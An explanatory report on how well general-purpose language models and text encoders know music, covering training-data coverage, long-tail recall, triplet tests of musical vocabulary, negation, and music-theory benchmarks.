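# Whether General-Purpose Language Models Know Enough About Specialised Fields Such as Music, and When They Need Adapting

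## What a general-purpose language model learns about a specialised field

A language model is a neural network that learns patterns in text by predicting missing or upcoming words. Developers train most language models on a broad mix of web pages, books and encyclopaedias, with no special emphasis on any one field, which makes them general-purpose. Companies and researchers use these models in specialised fields, often without further training for the field. A hospital might use one to summarise clinical notes, a bank to sort filings, and a music service to match requests such as "slow acoustic songs for a rainy evening" to recordings.

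Whether a general-purpose language model is good enough for a specialised field depends on what it learned about that field during its general training. Music is difficult because its technical vocabulary borrows ordinary words, its catalogue includes millions of names and titles, and much of what matters is sound, which text doesn't contain.

### Tokens, vectors and two kinds of model

Before training starts, a program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention adjusts each token's vector according to the other tokens in the text. After the last layer, the vector for "key" in "the key of D minor" differs from the vector for "key" in "the key to the flat". Pretraining, the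 first and longest stage of training, sets the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine the vectors and how each layer changes them. It needs no human labels, because the model learns by predicting tokens in the text, and the text contains the right answers.

What a language model is trained to predict determines what it is good for, as Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025) explain in a primer for non-specialists in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in masked tokens from the words on both sides. Models of this family usually serve as text encoders, which turn a piece of text into a vector and don't write anything. GPT-style generative models learn to predict each token from the ones to its left, so they can produce text one token at a time. Encoders tend to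 be small, often with a few hundred million parameters or fewer, while the largest generative models have more than a trillion.

The literature often uses "large language model" for both small encoders and chatbots, which causes a lot of confusion. Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2024), in *Evaluation of pretrained language models on music understanding*, use the term for six small encoders, which sorted musical labels better than chance, though inconsistently. These results do not show how well chatbots would do.

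An encoder produces one vector per token, while a search engine needs one per text. The usual remedy, and the one Vasilakis and colleagues applied, is to average the token vectors:

e = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n

The average e is the text's embedding. To compare two embeddings a and b, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from -1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

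A toy example, with invented vectors of two numbers each, shows the arithmetic. (Real embeddings have several hundred numbers.) Say an encoder gives "steel" the vector (1, 3) and "guitar" the vector (5, 1), so that "steel guitar" averages to (3, 2). Let "banjo" be (4, 1) and "snare drum" be (1, 4). Then:

- cos(steel guitar, banjo) = (3×4 + 2×1) / (√13 × √17) = 14 / 14.87 ≈ 0.94
- cos(steel guitar, snare drum) = (3×1 + 2×4) / (√13 × √17) = 11 / 14.87 ≈ 0.74

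The toy encoder places the steel guitar nearer to the banjo, as a musician would. If it had learned "steel" mostly from pages about metal and placed that token at (1, 5), the average would be (3, 3) and both similarities would be 0.86. That one badly placed token would be enough to remove the ordering.

In a two-tower music search system, developers train a text encoder and an audio encoder together so that a recording and a matching description get similar embeddings. The system then ranks recordings by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the request's embedding.

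### Four things that "knowing music" can mean

People who ask whether a model knows music may be asking whether it can tell word senses apart. A bridge can be a contrasting passage in a song, the piece of wood that holds up a violin's strings, or a way across a river. "Key" and "house" also have both musical and everyday senses. The best generative models now distinguish the senses of ordinary English words well. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) found that leading models scored about 95% at picking the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, while their own 298-million-parameter encoder, trained for the task, reached 90.5%. Models in the test choose from a list of senses, so these figures are a ceiling on how well they do without one. The test also does not specifically measure how well models understand musicians' usage.

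Facts about artists and works are separate from vocabulary. A model may interpret the word "gig" correctly and still fail to name Oasis as the band that played its first one at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. To recall this, it must have been trained on text that states the fact and must have retained it.

Stating a rule of harmony, such as that a minor triad is a minor third with a major third on top, is a different skill from applying it to notes, as in naming the chord in a particular bar or accurately moving a melody up a fourth. *Direct content-based retrieval from music scores images* (Luna-Barahona, Ríos-Vila and colleagues, 2026) describes generative models as strong on theory and history in words but weak at using that knowledge on scores. The paper gives this as background, drawing on earlier evaluations, and reading a score from an image adds a difficulty separate from applying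 theory.

Finally, a model that takes in only text has never processed a recording, but it can learn from the many written descriptions of sound. For *MuCPT*, a project to train a music model at Tencent, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) collected listeners' comments on about 860,000 songs. These comments describe timbre, mood and instrumentation. From such text a model can learn that reviewers call a certain guitar tone "fuzzy". Detecting that tone in a recording requires a model with audio input, such as the audio half of a two-tower system.

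Knowing what a field's words mean, knowing its facts and carrying out its tasks are separate abilities, and a test score measures only one at a time. Comparing genre labels tests word meanings and a quiz about singers tests facts, but neither predicts whether the model can transpose a tune.

### Why coverage is uneven

Little of the training text concerns the field. Tian and colleagues built their corpus by training a classifier to pick out music-related text and running it over Matrix, a public bilingual pretraining collection of about 4.5 trillion tokens. After cleaning and removing duplicates, they had roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the collection. The share before cleaning must be somewhat higher. Most of the music text came from web pages. Books and Wikipedia-style articles, where one would expect to find careful explanations of counterpoint, together came to about 600 million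 tokens, under 3% of the music text.

A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. Twenty billion tokens is more than BERT's entire training text, though later encoders such as ModernBERT have trained on far more than BERT did. But filtering can shrink that share before training. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics. "Entertainment", which groups music with film, television, celebrities and nightlife, made up 8.1%. After they applied FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps pages with a high score for educational value, the share fell to 1.6%. When they used another popular filter, DCLM-fasttext, instead, it was 8.8%. Pages that discuss music as art counted under "Art & Design", whose share barely changed with FineWeb-Edu, from 2.4% to 2.3%.

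So a developer's choice of filter can cut a model's exposure to pop music by four fifths without changing its exposure to art criticism. Developers have good reason to make that choice, because training on FineWeb-Edu raised a small test model's average score from 51.6% to 54.2% across nine benchmarks, none of them about popular music. Makers of commercial models rarely publish their filters, so users usually cannot find out which one was used.

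A field's share of the training text is concentrated on a few subjects. Millions of pages mention the Beatles, while a regional accordion style may appear on a dozen. The many facts, names and terms that each appear rarely are called the long tail, and specialists ask about them more often than casual listeners do.

Everyday senses also outweigh technical ones. On the web, "bridge" mostly means a structure over a river. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *BALANCER*, give the example of "the final shot was delayed", where an aerospace engineer means a launch but a model may infer a gun. When they fine-tuned small generative models to tell word senses apart, scores rose on standard tests, but the fine-tuned models did worse than the originals on two collections of hard and rare senses, of 476 and 370 items. Fine-tuning had evidently strengthened the common senses and weakened the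 rare ones.

The bias affects even everyday words. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on "may" and "must", and the larger ones, trained on general text, did better on the more common sense of each word. Extra conversational context helped them considerably. This matters for music because much musical text has no context. A catalogue tag is often a single word, such as "house" or "garage", with no surrounding words to move its vector away from the sense related to buildings.

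Tokenizers also cause problems by breaking rare words into pieces while keeping common ones whole, because they build their vocabularies from frequent character sequences. *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) reports that "certiorari" and "habeas corpus" take three to five tokens in the tokenizers of GPT-4o and LLaMA 3, compared with one or two in a tokenizer built for legal and financial text. "EBITDA", a measure of company earnings, takes three to five tokens in general tokenizers and one in the specialised tokenizer. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Materials Tokenization* (2025) describes materials-science terms breaking into unrelated fragments.

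It is less clear how much harm this splitting does. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) compared split and whole words in BERT and similar encoders and found that split words often got poorer vectors. Averaging the vectors of the pieces was usually the best way to combine them, and words split into more pieces did not reliably get worse vectors than words split into fewer. In chemistry, *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) found large gains in document search after giving ModernBERT a vocabulary drawn from chemical text. The larger vocabularies sometimes hurt, because the model trained too briefly to learn their rarest entries well. None of these measurements covers musical terms, but splitting seems likely to harm genre names from outside the English-speaking world.

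The simplest gap in a model's knowledge is facts newer than its training data. If an album came out after the developers collected their text, the model cannot recall it, however large the model is. A record released a month before collection is also at a disadvantage, because it has had far less time to gather reviews than a record from 1975. Tian and colleagues gave extra weight to newly released and little-known works in their corpus so that famous ones would not dominate.

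### How frequency relates to recall

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measures how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in a model's pretraining data. To estimate that number, the researchers identified the main entity in each question and in its answer (Dante and Florence, for the question of where Dante was born) and counted the documents that mention both. The count is rough, since of 300 matched documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

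Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team tested whether having fewer relevant documents lowers accuracy. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained it again from scratch after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training accordingly, which weakened the second model slightly overall, so some of the drop may not come from the missing facts. Still, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. The same team found that collecting more web text would help little. They ranked questions by document count in five corpora, and the rankings agreed closely (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others.

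Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, confirmed the link on a newer model, OLMo-7B, whose complete training text is public. They counted the training documents mentioning each of 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall correlated at 0.93. Predicting whether the model will recall an individual fact is harder. For English, the best single cutoff (108 documents) gave the right prediction 82% of the time, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been almost as accurate.

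Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. For 16 models between 1 and 405 billion parameters they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The two variables account for 60% of the variation in quality, and model size alone for 42%. By these coefficients, ten times as much literature on a topic raises quality about as much as doubling the model's size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

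The study has limits that matter for music. S counts papers, so it is only a proxy for frequency in the training text, which the team could not see. The design is correlational. A scholarly reference is also an unusual kind of fact, more standardised than a session musician's credits.

In the strongest models, however, rarity now affects recall more than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the opening of the Wikipedia passage where it appears, and as known if the model also answers direct and reversed questions about it in varied wording. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% from the least-visited. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before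 answering narrowed this recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

So when models of this size get a rare fact wrong, they have often stored it but failed to recall it. Smaller models store fewer of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version. The facts came from Wikipedia, so the finding does not extend to the many musicians who have no page there.

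Models score lower on a more demanding test. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked about long-tail facts for which documents give more than one account, and scored whether a model recalled every account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for 5.48% of questions on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%.

All of these studies tested generative models, whose answers can be marked. An encoder outputs a vector instead, so if it hasn't learned a rare term, that can show up only in the vector's position.

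### Ways to adapt a model

Domain adaptation is any step that fits a general-purpose model to a field, by further training or by supplying knowledge at the time of use. The lightest form is to add context to the input, such as a one-line definition beside a bare genre tag. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant passages and gives them to a generative model along with the question. Contrastive fine-tuning trains an encoder further on matching items, such as a song and its description, so that their embeddings move closer together and away from those of other items. Continued pretraining resumes next-word or masked-word prediction on text from the field. Tian and colleagues gathered their music corpus for this purpose. Fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples of a task, such as questions with their answers. Pretraining a new model from scratch on the field's own text takes far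 more computation than any of these, but it also lets the developers choose the tokenizer's vocabulary.

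## Testing whether a text encoder knows the field's vocabulary

Testing a text encoder's vocabulary means checking where it places a field's terms relative to one another. An encoder that puts "violin" closer to "trumpet" than to "cello" has not learned what a musician means by those words. The triplet test scores the encoder on sets of three terms, each made up of an anchor, a related term called the positive and a less related term called the negative. The encoder passes a triplet if it embeds the anchor closer to the positive than to the negative.

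### From a tree of terms to a score

Asking an expert which of two terms is more closely related to a third works for fifty triplets, but not for fifty thousand. Testers can take the answers from an ontology instead, meaning a tree in which each term hangs under a broader one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an ontology that covers the field's terms.
2. For each pair of terms, count the steps along the branches from one to the other. This is their tree distance, d.
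3. Form every triplet of anchor a, positive p and negative n for which d(a, p) < d(a, n).
4. Read through the triplets and remove those that a knowledgeable person could not judge.
5. Embed the three terms, usually inside a short phrase such as "The sound of cello".
6. Count the triplet as correct if cos(a, p) > cos(a, n). The score is the share of correct triplets, and guessing gives 50%.

Vasilakis and colleagues took their tree from the ontology of AudioSet, Google's collection of about 1.8 million ten-second YouTube clips. The ontology lists 632 kinds of sound, and they used its branches for musical instruments and music genres, which have fewer than 200 labels.

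In that tree, Google's *Violin, fiddle* entry and Google's *Cello* entry both hang under "Bowed string instrument", while Google's *Trumpet* entry hangs under "Brass instrument". Both families hang under "Musical instrument". The distances are therefore:

- violin → bowed string instrument → cello: 2 steps
- violin → bowed string instrument → musical instrument → brass instrument → trumpet: 4 steps

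In the tree, violin is 2 steps from cello and 4 from trumpet, so (violin, cello, trumpet) is a valid triplet. If an encoder gives cosine similarities of 0.71 for violin and cello and 0.58 for violin and trumpet (invented figures), the triplet counts as correct. It would also count as correct at 0.71 and 0.70, because the test ignores the size of the margin. Swapping violin and cello gives a second valid triplet. With the trumpet as the anchor, both string instruments are 4 steps away, so the tree doesn't determine which should be more similar to it.

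Step counts can also mislead, because a label near the top of the tree is only a few steps from every other label. The didgeridoo sits directly under "Musical instrument", so by step count a piano is closer to a didgeridoo than to a cello. Hip hop is likewise closer to classical music than to drum and bass, which is one level further down. Vasilakis and colleagues removed these and similar triplets by hand and kept 37,640 instrument triplets and 13,633 genre triplets.

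Filtering by hand limits the test to what the testers know. The three researchers acknowledge that their knowledge of Western music shaped the selection and that they may have wrongly dropped some triplets. If a tester removes a triplet about the sitar because it seems too hard to judge, the test can't detect when an encoder has misplaced the sitar.

The test is also limited because AudioSet's designers wanted labels that typical listeners would recognise without explanation. The ontology omits the viola from its instrument branch, and opera is the only classical genre it lists. A high score on these labels would therefore be weak evidence that an encoder knows specialist vocabulary, but a low score is more worrying because the labels are so common.

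### What six small encoders scored

Vasilakis and colleagues tested six encoders from the Sentence Transformers library. Their developers had pretrained them on general text, then trained them on pairs of similar sentences so that the averaged token vectors would work as sentence embeddings. The largest, all-mpnet-base-v2, has about 110 million parameters. The team put each label into 20 phrases, such as "A song with cello" and "Music of cello", and averaged the accuracy over the phrases. They also tried AudioSet's one-sentence definitions, with and without the label, and a set of negated labels.

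The table gives accuracy in percent, with instruments before the slash and genres after it.

| Encoder | Label in a phrase | Definition without label | Definition with label | Negated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.3 / 76.4 | 72.5 / 72.7 | 83.2 / 84.9 | 41.1 / 43.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 62.4 / 69.6 | 73.9 / 69.5 | 75.8 / 71.5 | 37.2 / 42.3 |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | 62.7 / 70.9 | 72.4 / 70.2 | 81.8 / 79.5 | 33.8 / 37.3 |
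| MiniLM, 6 layers | 65.8 / 70.5 | 72.7 / 69.3 | 80.9 / 79.7 | 37.4 / 41.4 |
| Paraphrase-ALBERT | 69.6 / 66.5 | 68.8 / 74.6 | 79.9 / 80.1 | 33.4 / 35.6 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM, 3 layers | 63.2 / 66.9 | 67.7 / 70.2 | 81.6 / 76.8 | 29.0 / 34.3 |

The table in this report corrects the paper's genre figures for definitions, because the paper's two genre column headings are almost certainly swapped. They assign the higher scores to definitions without the label, but the paper reports in its text that leaving out the label lowered accuracy in every experiment. The instrument columns agree with the text.

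With labels in phrases, accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. If an encoder represents the terms well enough to place a share k of the triplets correctly, and gets half of the rest right by chance, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. By this rough measure, k was about 53% for all-mpnet-base-v2 on genres and about 25% for DistilRoBERTa on instruments. The study has no score for human musicians, which would have shown how many of the remaining errors come from the tree.

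The large number of triplets makes the scores look more precise than they are. The 37,640 instrument triplets use fewer than 200 labels, so each label appears in more than 560 triplets on average, and one badly placed term can cause hundreds of errors. Counting errors per label would help someone choose an encoder, because a few misplaced terms are easier to fix than a general weakness.

A good score on one part of the vocabulary does not carry over to another. Paraphrase-ALBERT came second on instruments and last on genres.

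The wording around the label also changed the results. Across the 20 phrases, the standard deviation ranged from 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The two best encoders on instruments were only 1.7 points apart, so a test with a single phrase could easily have reversed their order. Part of the variation comes from averaging the label with the words around it. In "Song with cello recorded", the label is only one of the four words that contribute to the embedding. Some phrases also suit instruments better than genres ("Music made with jazz" is odd English), so some of the variation comes from the phrases rather than the encoders.

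### Whether encoders use a definition

Adding a definition to the label raised accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 1.9 to 19.1 points. The three-layer MiniLM, the third-weakest encoder on instruments, reached 81.6% with definitions, more than ten points above the largest encoder without them. For a catalogue with a few hundred tags, writing a sentence about each tag takes little work, and it helped more than choosing a better encoder.

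The six encoders did use the definitions, although Vasilakis and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that the encoders depend on specific words and cannot properly use the context. Their evidence was that accuracy fell when they took the label out of the definition. But this removes information, and a human reader would probably do worse too. It is fairer to compare the definition alone with the label alone. On instruments, the definition alone did better for five of the six encoders, by 1.2 to 11.5 points. On genres it did better for two, and three of the other four lost 1.2 points or less.

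The encoders may have used the definitions in a shallow way, though. AudioSet's definitions of the violin and the cello both mention four strings tuned in perfect fifths. The violin's definition shares six words with the cello's (string, strings, four, tuned, perfect, fifths) and one with the trumpet's (played), not counting grammatical words or "sound" and "instrument", which appear in all three. A program that counted shared words would get this triplet right without any knowledge of instruments. The trumpet's definition even contains the word "brass", the name of its family in the tree.

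### Matching concepts or matching words

A test for this has to compare encoders with a plain word-matcher on queries that avoid the technical term. Kim (2026) did that for aerospace engineering in *STELLA*, using search instead of triplets. Kim cut NASA technical reports into about 2.4 million short passages, selected 500 dense in technical terms, and had GPT-5 write two queries for each. One query used the passage's terms and the other replaced them with descriptions, so "propellant" became a substance that a rocket burns to move.

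Kim scored the results with nDCG@10, which depends on how high the right passage ranks among the top ten results. With one right passage per query, the score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 if the passage is not among them. The baseline was BM25, a standard ranking formula that matches words and gives rare ones more weight.

BM25 scored 0.773 when the queries contained the terms, ahead of four of the seven encoders, and 0.545 when the queries only described them. This drop is expected because BM25 matches words, but most encoders did surprisingly little better without the terms. Llama-Embed-Nemotron, an 8-billion-parameter encoder made from a generative model, scored 0.735 and clearly beat BM25. Qwen3-Embedding, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.608. Two others scored within 0.025 of BM25, and the remaining three scored below it. BGE-M3, a popular encoder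 with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.272 lower without the terms than with them, a bigger drop than BM25's.

BM25's score of 0.545 also exposes a weakness in the benchmark. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from the passage and its neighbours, so they probably still share some words with the text they should retrieve. The gap between the two kinds of query therefore understates how much the models rely on shared words. GPT-5's queries may also be tidier than the ones engineers type. Kim attributes Nemotron's lead to its size and its bidirectional attention, which most generative models lack. That may be right, but Nemotron has both properties, so its lead does not show which of them matters.

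Music search has the same problem, since a listener may remember "that droning Australian wind instrument" but not the word "didgeridoo". Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of STELLA on musical terms.

Shared words cause a second kind of failure when two texts contain exactly the same words in a different order. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, wrote captions for 400 recordings and swapped one property between two instruments, so that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became a clean guitar and a distorted piano. They embedded the captions with the text encoders of four systems trained on music and measured cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity).

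The median distance between a caption and its swapped version was 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the encoder. The distance to a paraphrase, which used synonyms and kept the meaning, was 0.062 to 0.122, and captions of other recordings were 0.37 to 0.71 away. So every encoder placed a caption closer to its swapped version, which changed the meaning, than to its paraphrase. Cheng and Lerch suggest that training on tags and short phrases does little to teach the encoders which adjective belongs to which instrument, though they did not test this explanation.

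A triplet test on single labels cannot detect whether an encoder ignores word order, because it never tests labels in combination. An encoder can place "guitar", "piano" and "distorted" correctly relative to other labels and still return much the same search results for "clean guitar over distorted piano" as for "distorted guitar over clean piano".

### Negation

The six encoders did worst on negation. Vasilakis and colleagues took each unique pair of anchor and positive from their triplets and added a negated label as the negative, in four phrasings such as "No X" and "Doesn't sound like X". This gave 8,284 instrument triplets and 3,756 genre triplets. Averaged over the phrasings, the encoders scored 29% to 43%. The best result for a single phrasing was 49.6%, for the six-layer MiniLM on genres with "No X", and the worst was 23.6%, for the three-layer MiniLM on instruments with "Not the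 sound of X".

The meaning of these figures depends on which label the researchers negated, and the paper doesn't make this clear. It describes the new negative as "a negation of the anchor and positive labels". For the pair violin and cello, that could mean "no violin", "no cello" or two triplets, one with each.

The two kinds of negative would make quite different tests. With "no violin" as the negative, the encoder has to place "violin" closer to "cello" than to "no violin", which is hard for any encoder that gives weight to shared words. With "no cello", it passes if adding "no" moves "cello" away from "violin", and an encoder that is barely affected by "no" should score near 50%. A set with both kinds could produce scores in the thirties from an encoder that fails almost every triplet of the first kind and passes a good majority of the second. The scores are low whichever negatives were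 used, but they don't show how often an encoder confuses a label with its own negation.

It is also debatable whether "violin" should be closer to "cello" than to "no violin". For a listener who wants to exclude violins, it should be. But if similarity means sharing a topic, "no violin" is about violins, and it is defensible for the encoder to place "violin" closer to it than to "cello".

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared negated sentences with ordinary sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, and found that sentence encoders follow the topic. For pairs rated below 0.2, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the two were about level (52%). The partner was usually closer only for near-paraphrases, rated above 0.8, where this happened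 in 77% of cases. The encoders therefore treat a negated sentence as roughly equivalent to the original. In the music triplets, the positive is often a loosely related instrument, so such an encoder will tend to put the negated label closer. The below-chance scores therefore partly reflect how distant the positives were.

Newer encoders handle negation better. Cao also ran a harder test, in which the encoder must pick the one true paraphrase from three sentences that mix negation and antonyms, so guessing gives 33%. The all-mpnet-base-v2 encoder, which Vasilakis and colleagues had also tested, scored 31%, while eight newer encoders of up to about 560 million parameters scored 47% to 69%. Three encoders made from generative models scored 55%, 59% and 82%, so a larger base model does not guarantee a good score. Cao then used 200 examples to give more weight to some dimensions of the embedding,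 which raised the eight newer encoders' average from 59% to 74% without retraining. The vectors evidently contained more information about negation than plain cosine similarity captured.

Listeners do use negation when they search for and tag music. MagnaTagATune, a collection of recordings for testing music taggers, includes tags such as "not rock" and "no piano". *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a two-tower system, did particularly badly on these tags because its text encoder gave "not rock" nearly the same embedding as "rock", even though the system had been extensively adapted to music by training on 44 million recordings with accompanying text.

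### Whether the scores call for adaptation

Vasilakis and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models need adapting to music, but they did not adapt one and compare it with the original. The best direct evidence is therefore MuLan's triplet test. Huang and colleagues started MuLan's text encoder from BERT and trained it only to match texts with recordings. They tested it against general-purpose encoders on two sets of triplets.

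The first set had five triplets for each of 141 musical classes from AudioSet. The anchor was the class name, the positive was its description, and the negative was the description of another class picked at random. The second set had 1,000 triplets from playlists compiled by experts. The anchor was a playlist's title, the positive was its description, and the negative was another playlist's description. The table gives accuracy in percent.

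| Text encoder | AudioSet classes | Playlists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, as released | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| SBERT, trained on sentence pairs | 88.9 | 94.2 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| SimCSE, trained on sentences | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| MuLan, trained on all its music text | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| MuLan, trained on AudioSet labels only | 81.8 | 69.3 |

MuLan's music-trained text encoder scored about 11 points higher than raw BERT on both sets, but only 1.6 points higher on AudioSet and 0.9 on playlists than the best general-purpose sentence encoder. With 1,000 triplets and accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the playlist gain could be chance. MuLan's other version, with a different audio encoder, scored 94.5% on playlists, slightly below SimCSE. MuLan also had an advantage on AudioSet because its training text included AudioSet's labels. A general-purpose encoder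 trained to compare sentences therefore provides most of the improvement over BERT.

The last row suggests that adapting an encoder on too little text can make it worse. When Huang and colleagues trained MuLan on AudioSet's labels alone, its text encoder scored 69.3% on playlists, nearly 16 points below the BERT model it had started from. They averaged BERT's token vectors but took MuLan's embedding from a single token, though that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Class names such as "Steelpan" do not teach an encoder what "relaxing Korean pop" means, and the training seems to have damaged the knowledge BERT already had.

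MuLan's triplets are also much easier than those of Vasilakis and colleagues. MuLan's negatives are randomly chosen descriptions, which are usually about something obviously different. In the triplets made from the tree, all three terms are instruments and the negative is only a little further from the anchor than the positive is. SBERT, which belongs to the same family of models as the six encoders, scored 89% and 94% on MuLan's triplets. Much the same encoder can therefore have an "accuracy on music" of 65% or 90% depending on the negatives, so a score is close to meaningless unless the negatives are described. For a music service, the relevant negatives are the ones its users would complain about, such as bluegrass in a search for old-time fiddle music.

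The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Vasilakis and colleagues made. Their six encoders misplace many common musical labels, and a system that embeds bare tags with one of them will make mistakes. *I can listen but cannot read* (Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels, 2024) reported that the text encoders of two-tower systems, already trained on music, did no better on instrument triplets from another ontology, scoring 49% to 59%. But supplying definitions fixed much of the problem for the six encoders without further training. Negation and word arrangement are general weaknesses of encoders, and training on music alone did not remove them.

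The six encoders also date from around 2021. The ones that Cao and Kim tested are newer and in some cases seventy times larger. Several did much better on negation or on queries without the technical term, but those results don't measure knowledge of musical vocabulary. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the musical triplet test on an encoder released in 2025 or 2026. The 2024 study came out of a workshop on language processing for music. The workshop's latest proceedings, Epure, Oramas and colleagues (2026), *The 4th Workshop on NLP for Music and Audio*, contain nine papers, and none appears to repeat the test. How well current encoders know musical terms is therefore unknown, and it would be a mistake to quote the 2024 percentages for them.

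Testing a particular encoder takes little work, since Vasilakis and colleagues published their triplets and code. A team with its own catalogue would learn more by building triplets from its own tags, including the regional genres that AudioSet leaves out. It should use near misses as negatives, try several phrasings and score a simple word-counting program on the same triplets. If the encoder does not beat the word counter, its score is weak evidence of whether it knows the terms.

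## Testing what a generative model knows and can reason about

A generative model writes its answers, so a tester can mark them directly instead of comparing vectors. Such a test is easy to run but easy to get wrong. In published music tests, models have scored well by working out the right option without the music, and have scored below chance because they answered in an unexpected format.

### Separate questions for facts, theory and application

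An evaluator can ask all three kinds of question about the jazz standard "Satin Doll". Asking who composed it (Duke Ellington and Billy Strayhorn) tests factual knowledge. Asking which chord can replace G7 in a tritone substitution tests theory; the answer is D♭7, because both chords contain the notes B and F. Giving the model the tune's chords and asking where the composers made such a substitution tests application. These abilities are separate, so each kind of question needs its own score.

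Questions that test factual knowledge work best when the model writes its own answer, because guesses are then rarely correct. For MusicSimpleQA, a set of music questions with short answers, Tian and colleagues had another language model compare each reply with the correct answer. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but guessing inflates the score. With four options, a model that knows 60% of the facts and guesses the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% on average.

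Writing good multiple-choice questions takes several rounds of filtering. *The Role of Large Language Models in Musicology* (2024) describes how the TrustMus test began as 7,500 questions that a language model wrote from articles in the Grove dictionary of music. The same model discarded 2,632 that were off the subject or had no single clear answer. The researchers then gave a model each remaining question with its source article and dropped the ones it still got wrong, treating them as ambiguous or unusable. This left 3,285. They also removed the simple questions, leaving 1,081, so a TrustMus score understates how much of the dictionary a model knows.

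When a test asks a model to apply musical rules, a program can work out the answers. *Towards an AI Musician* (2025) turns rules about beats and intervals into small programs that write sheet-music questions and their solutions, so nobody has to check the answers by hand. But questions that people ask about real scores often take several steps to answer. *CSyMR* (2026) includes an example that a model gets wrong when it reasons step by step but gets right when it can call music21, a software library for analysing scores.

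How much reasoning a question requires depends on what information the tester includes in it. *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis* (2026) presents the same musical fact in four versions, each further from the answer, with 72 items for each of five tasks. For a change of key, the first version states the conclusion, the second names the old and new keys, the third names the pivot chord (a chord that belongs to both keys), and the fourth lists only the notes in that chord. Comparing the four scores shows whether a model lacks the rule or knows it but fails to work through the steps.

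The same study varied the format of the report that a model received about a piece, using 60 pairs of questions. Music Flamingo, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trained on music, scored 100% in one format and 35% in another. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 100% to 90%. When the report stated a false conclusion, both models followed it in every pair. So a model can get full marks on an "application" test just by reading, if the questions contain their own conclusions.

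### Scores on theory in words

Leading models do well on text-only music theory questions. In *MuseAgent-1*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions on topics such as key signatures, rhythm and musical form. GPT-4.1 scored 86.7%, GPT-4o 85.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Smaller models did worse. Qwen2.5 scored 79.8% with 32 billion parameters and 71.3% with 7 billion, and the weakest of the 12 scored 60.3%. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write the questions, which may have favoured OpenAI's models slightly.

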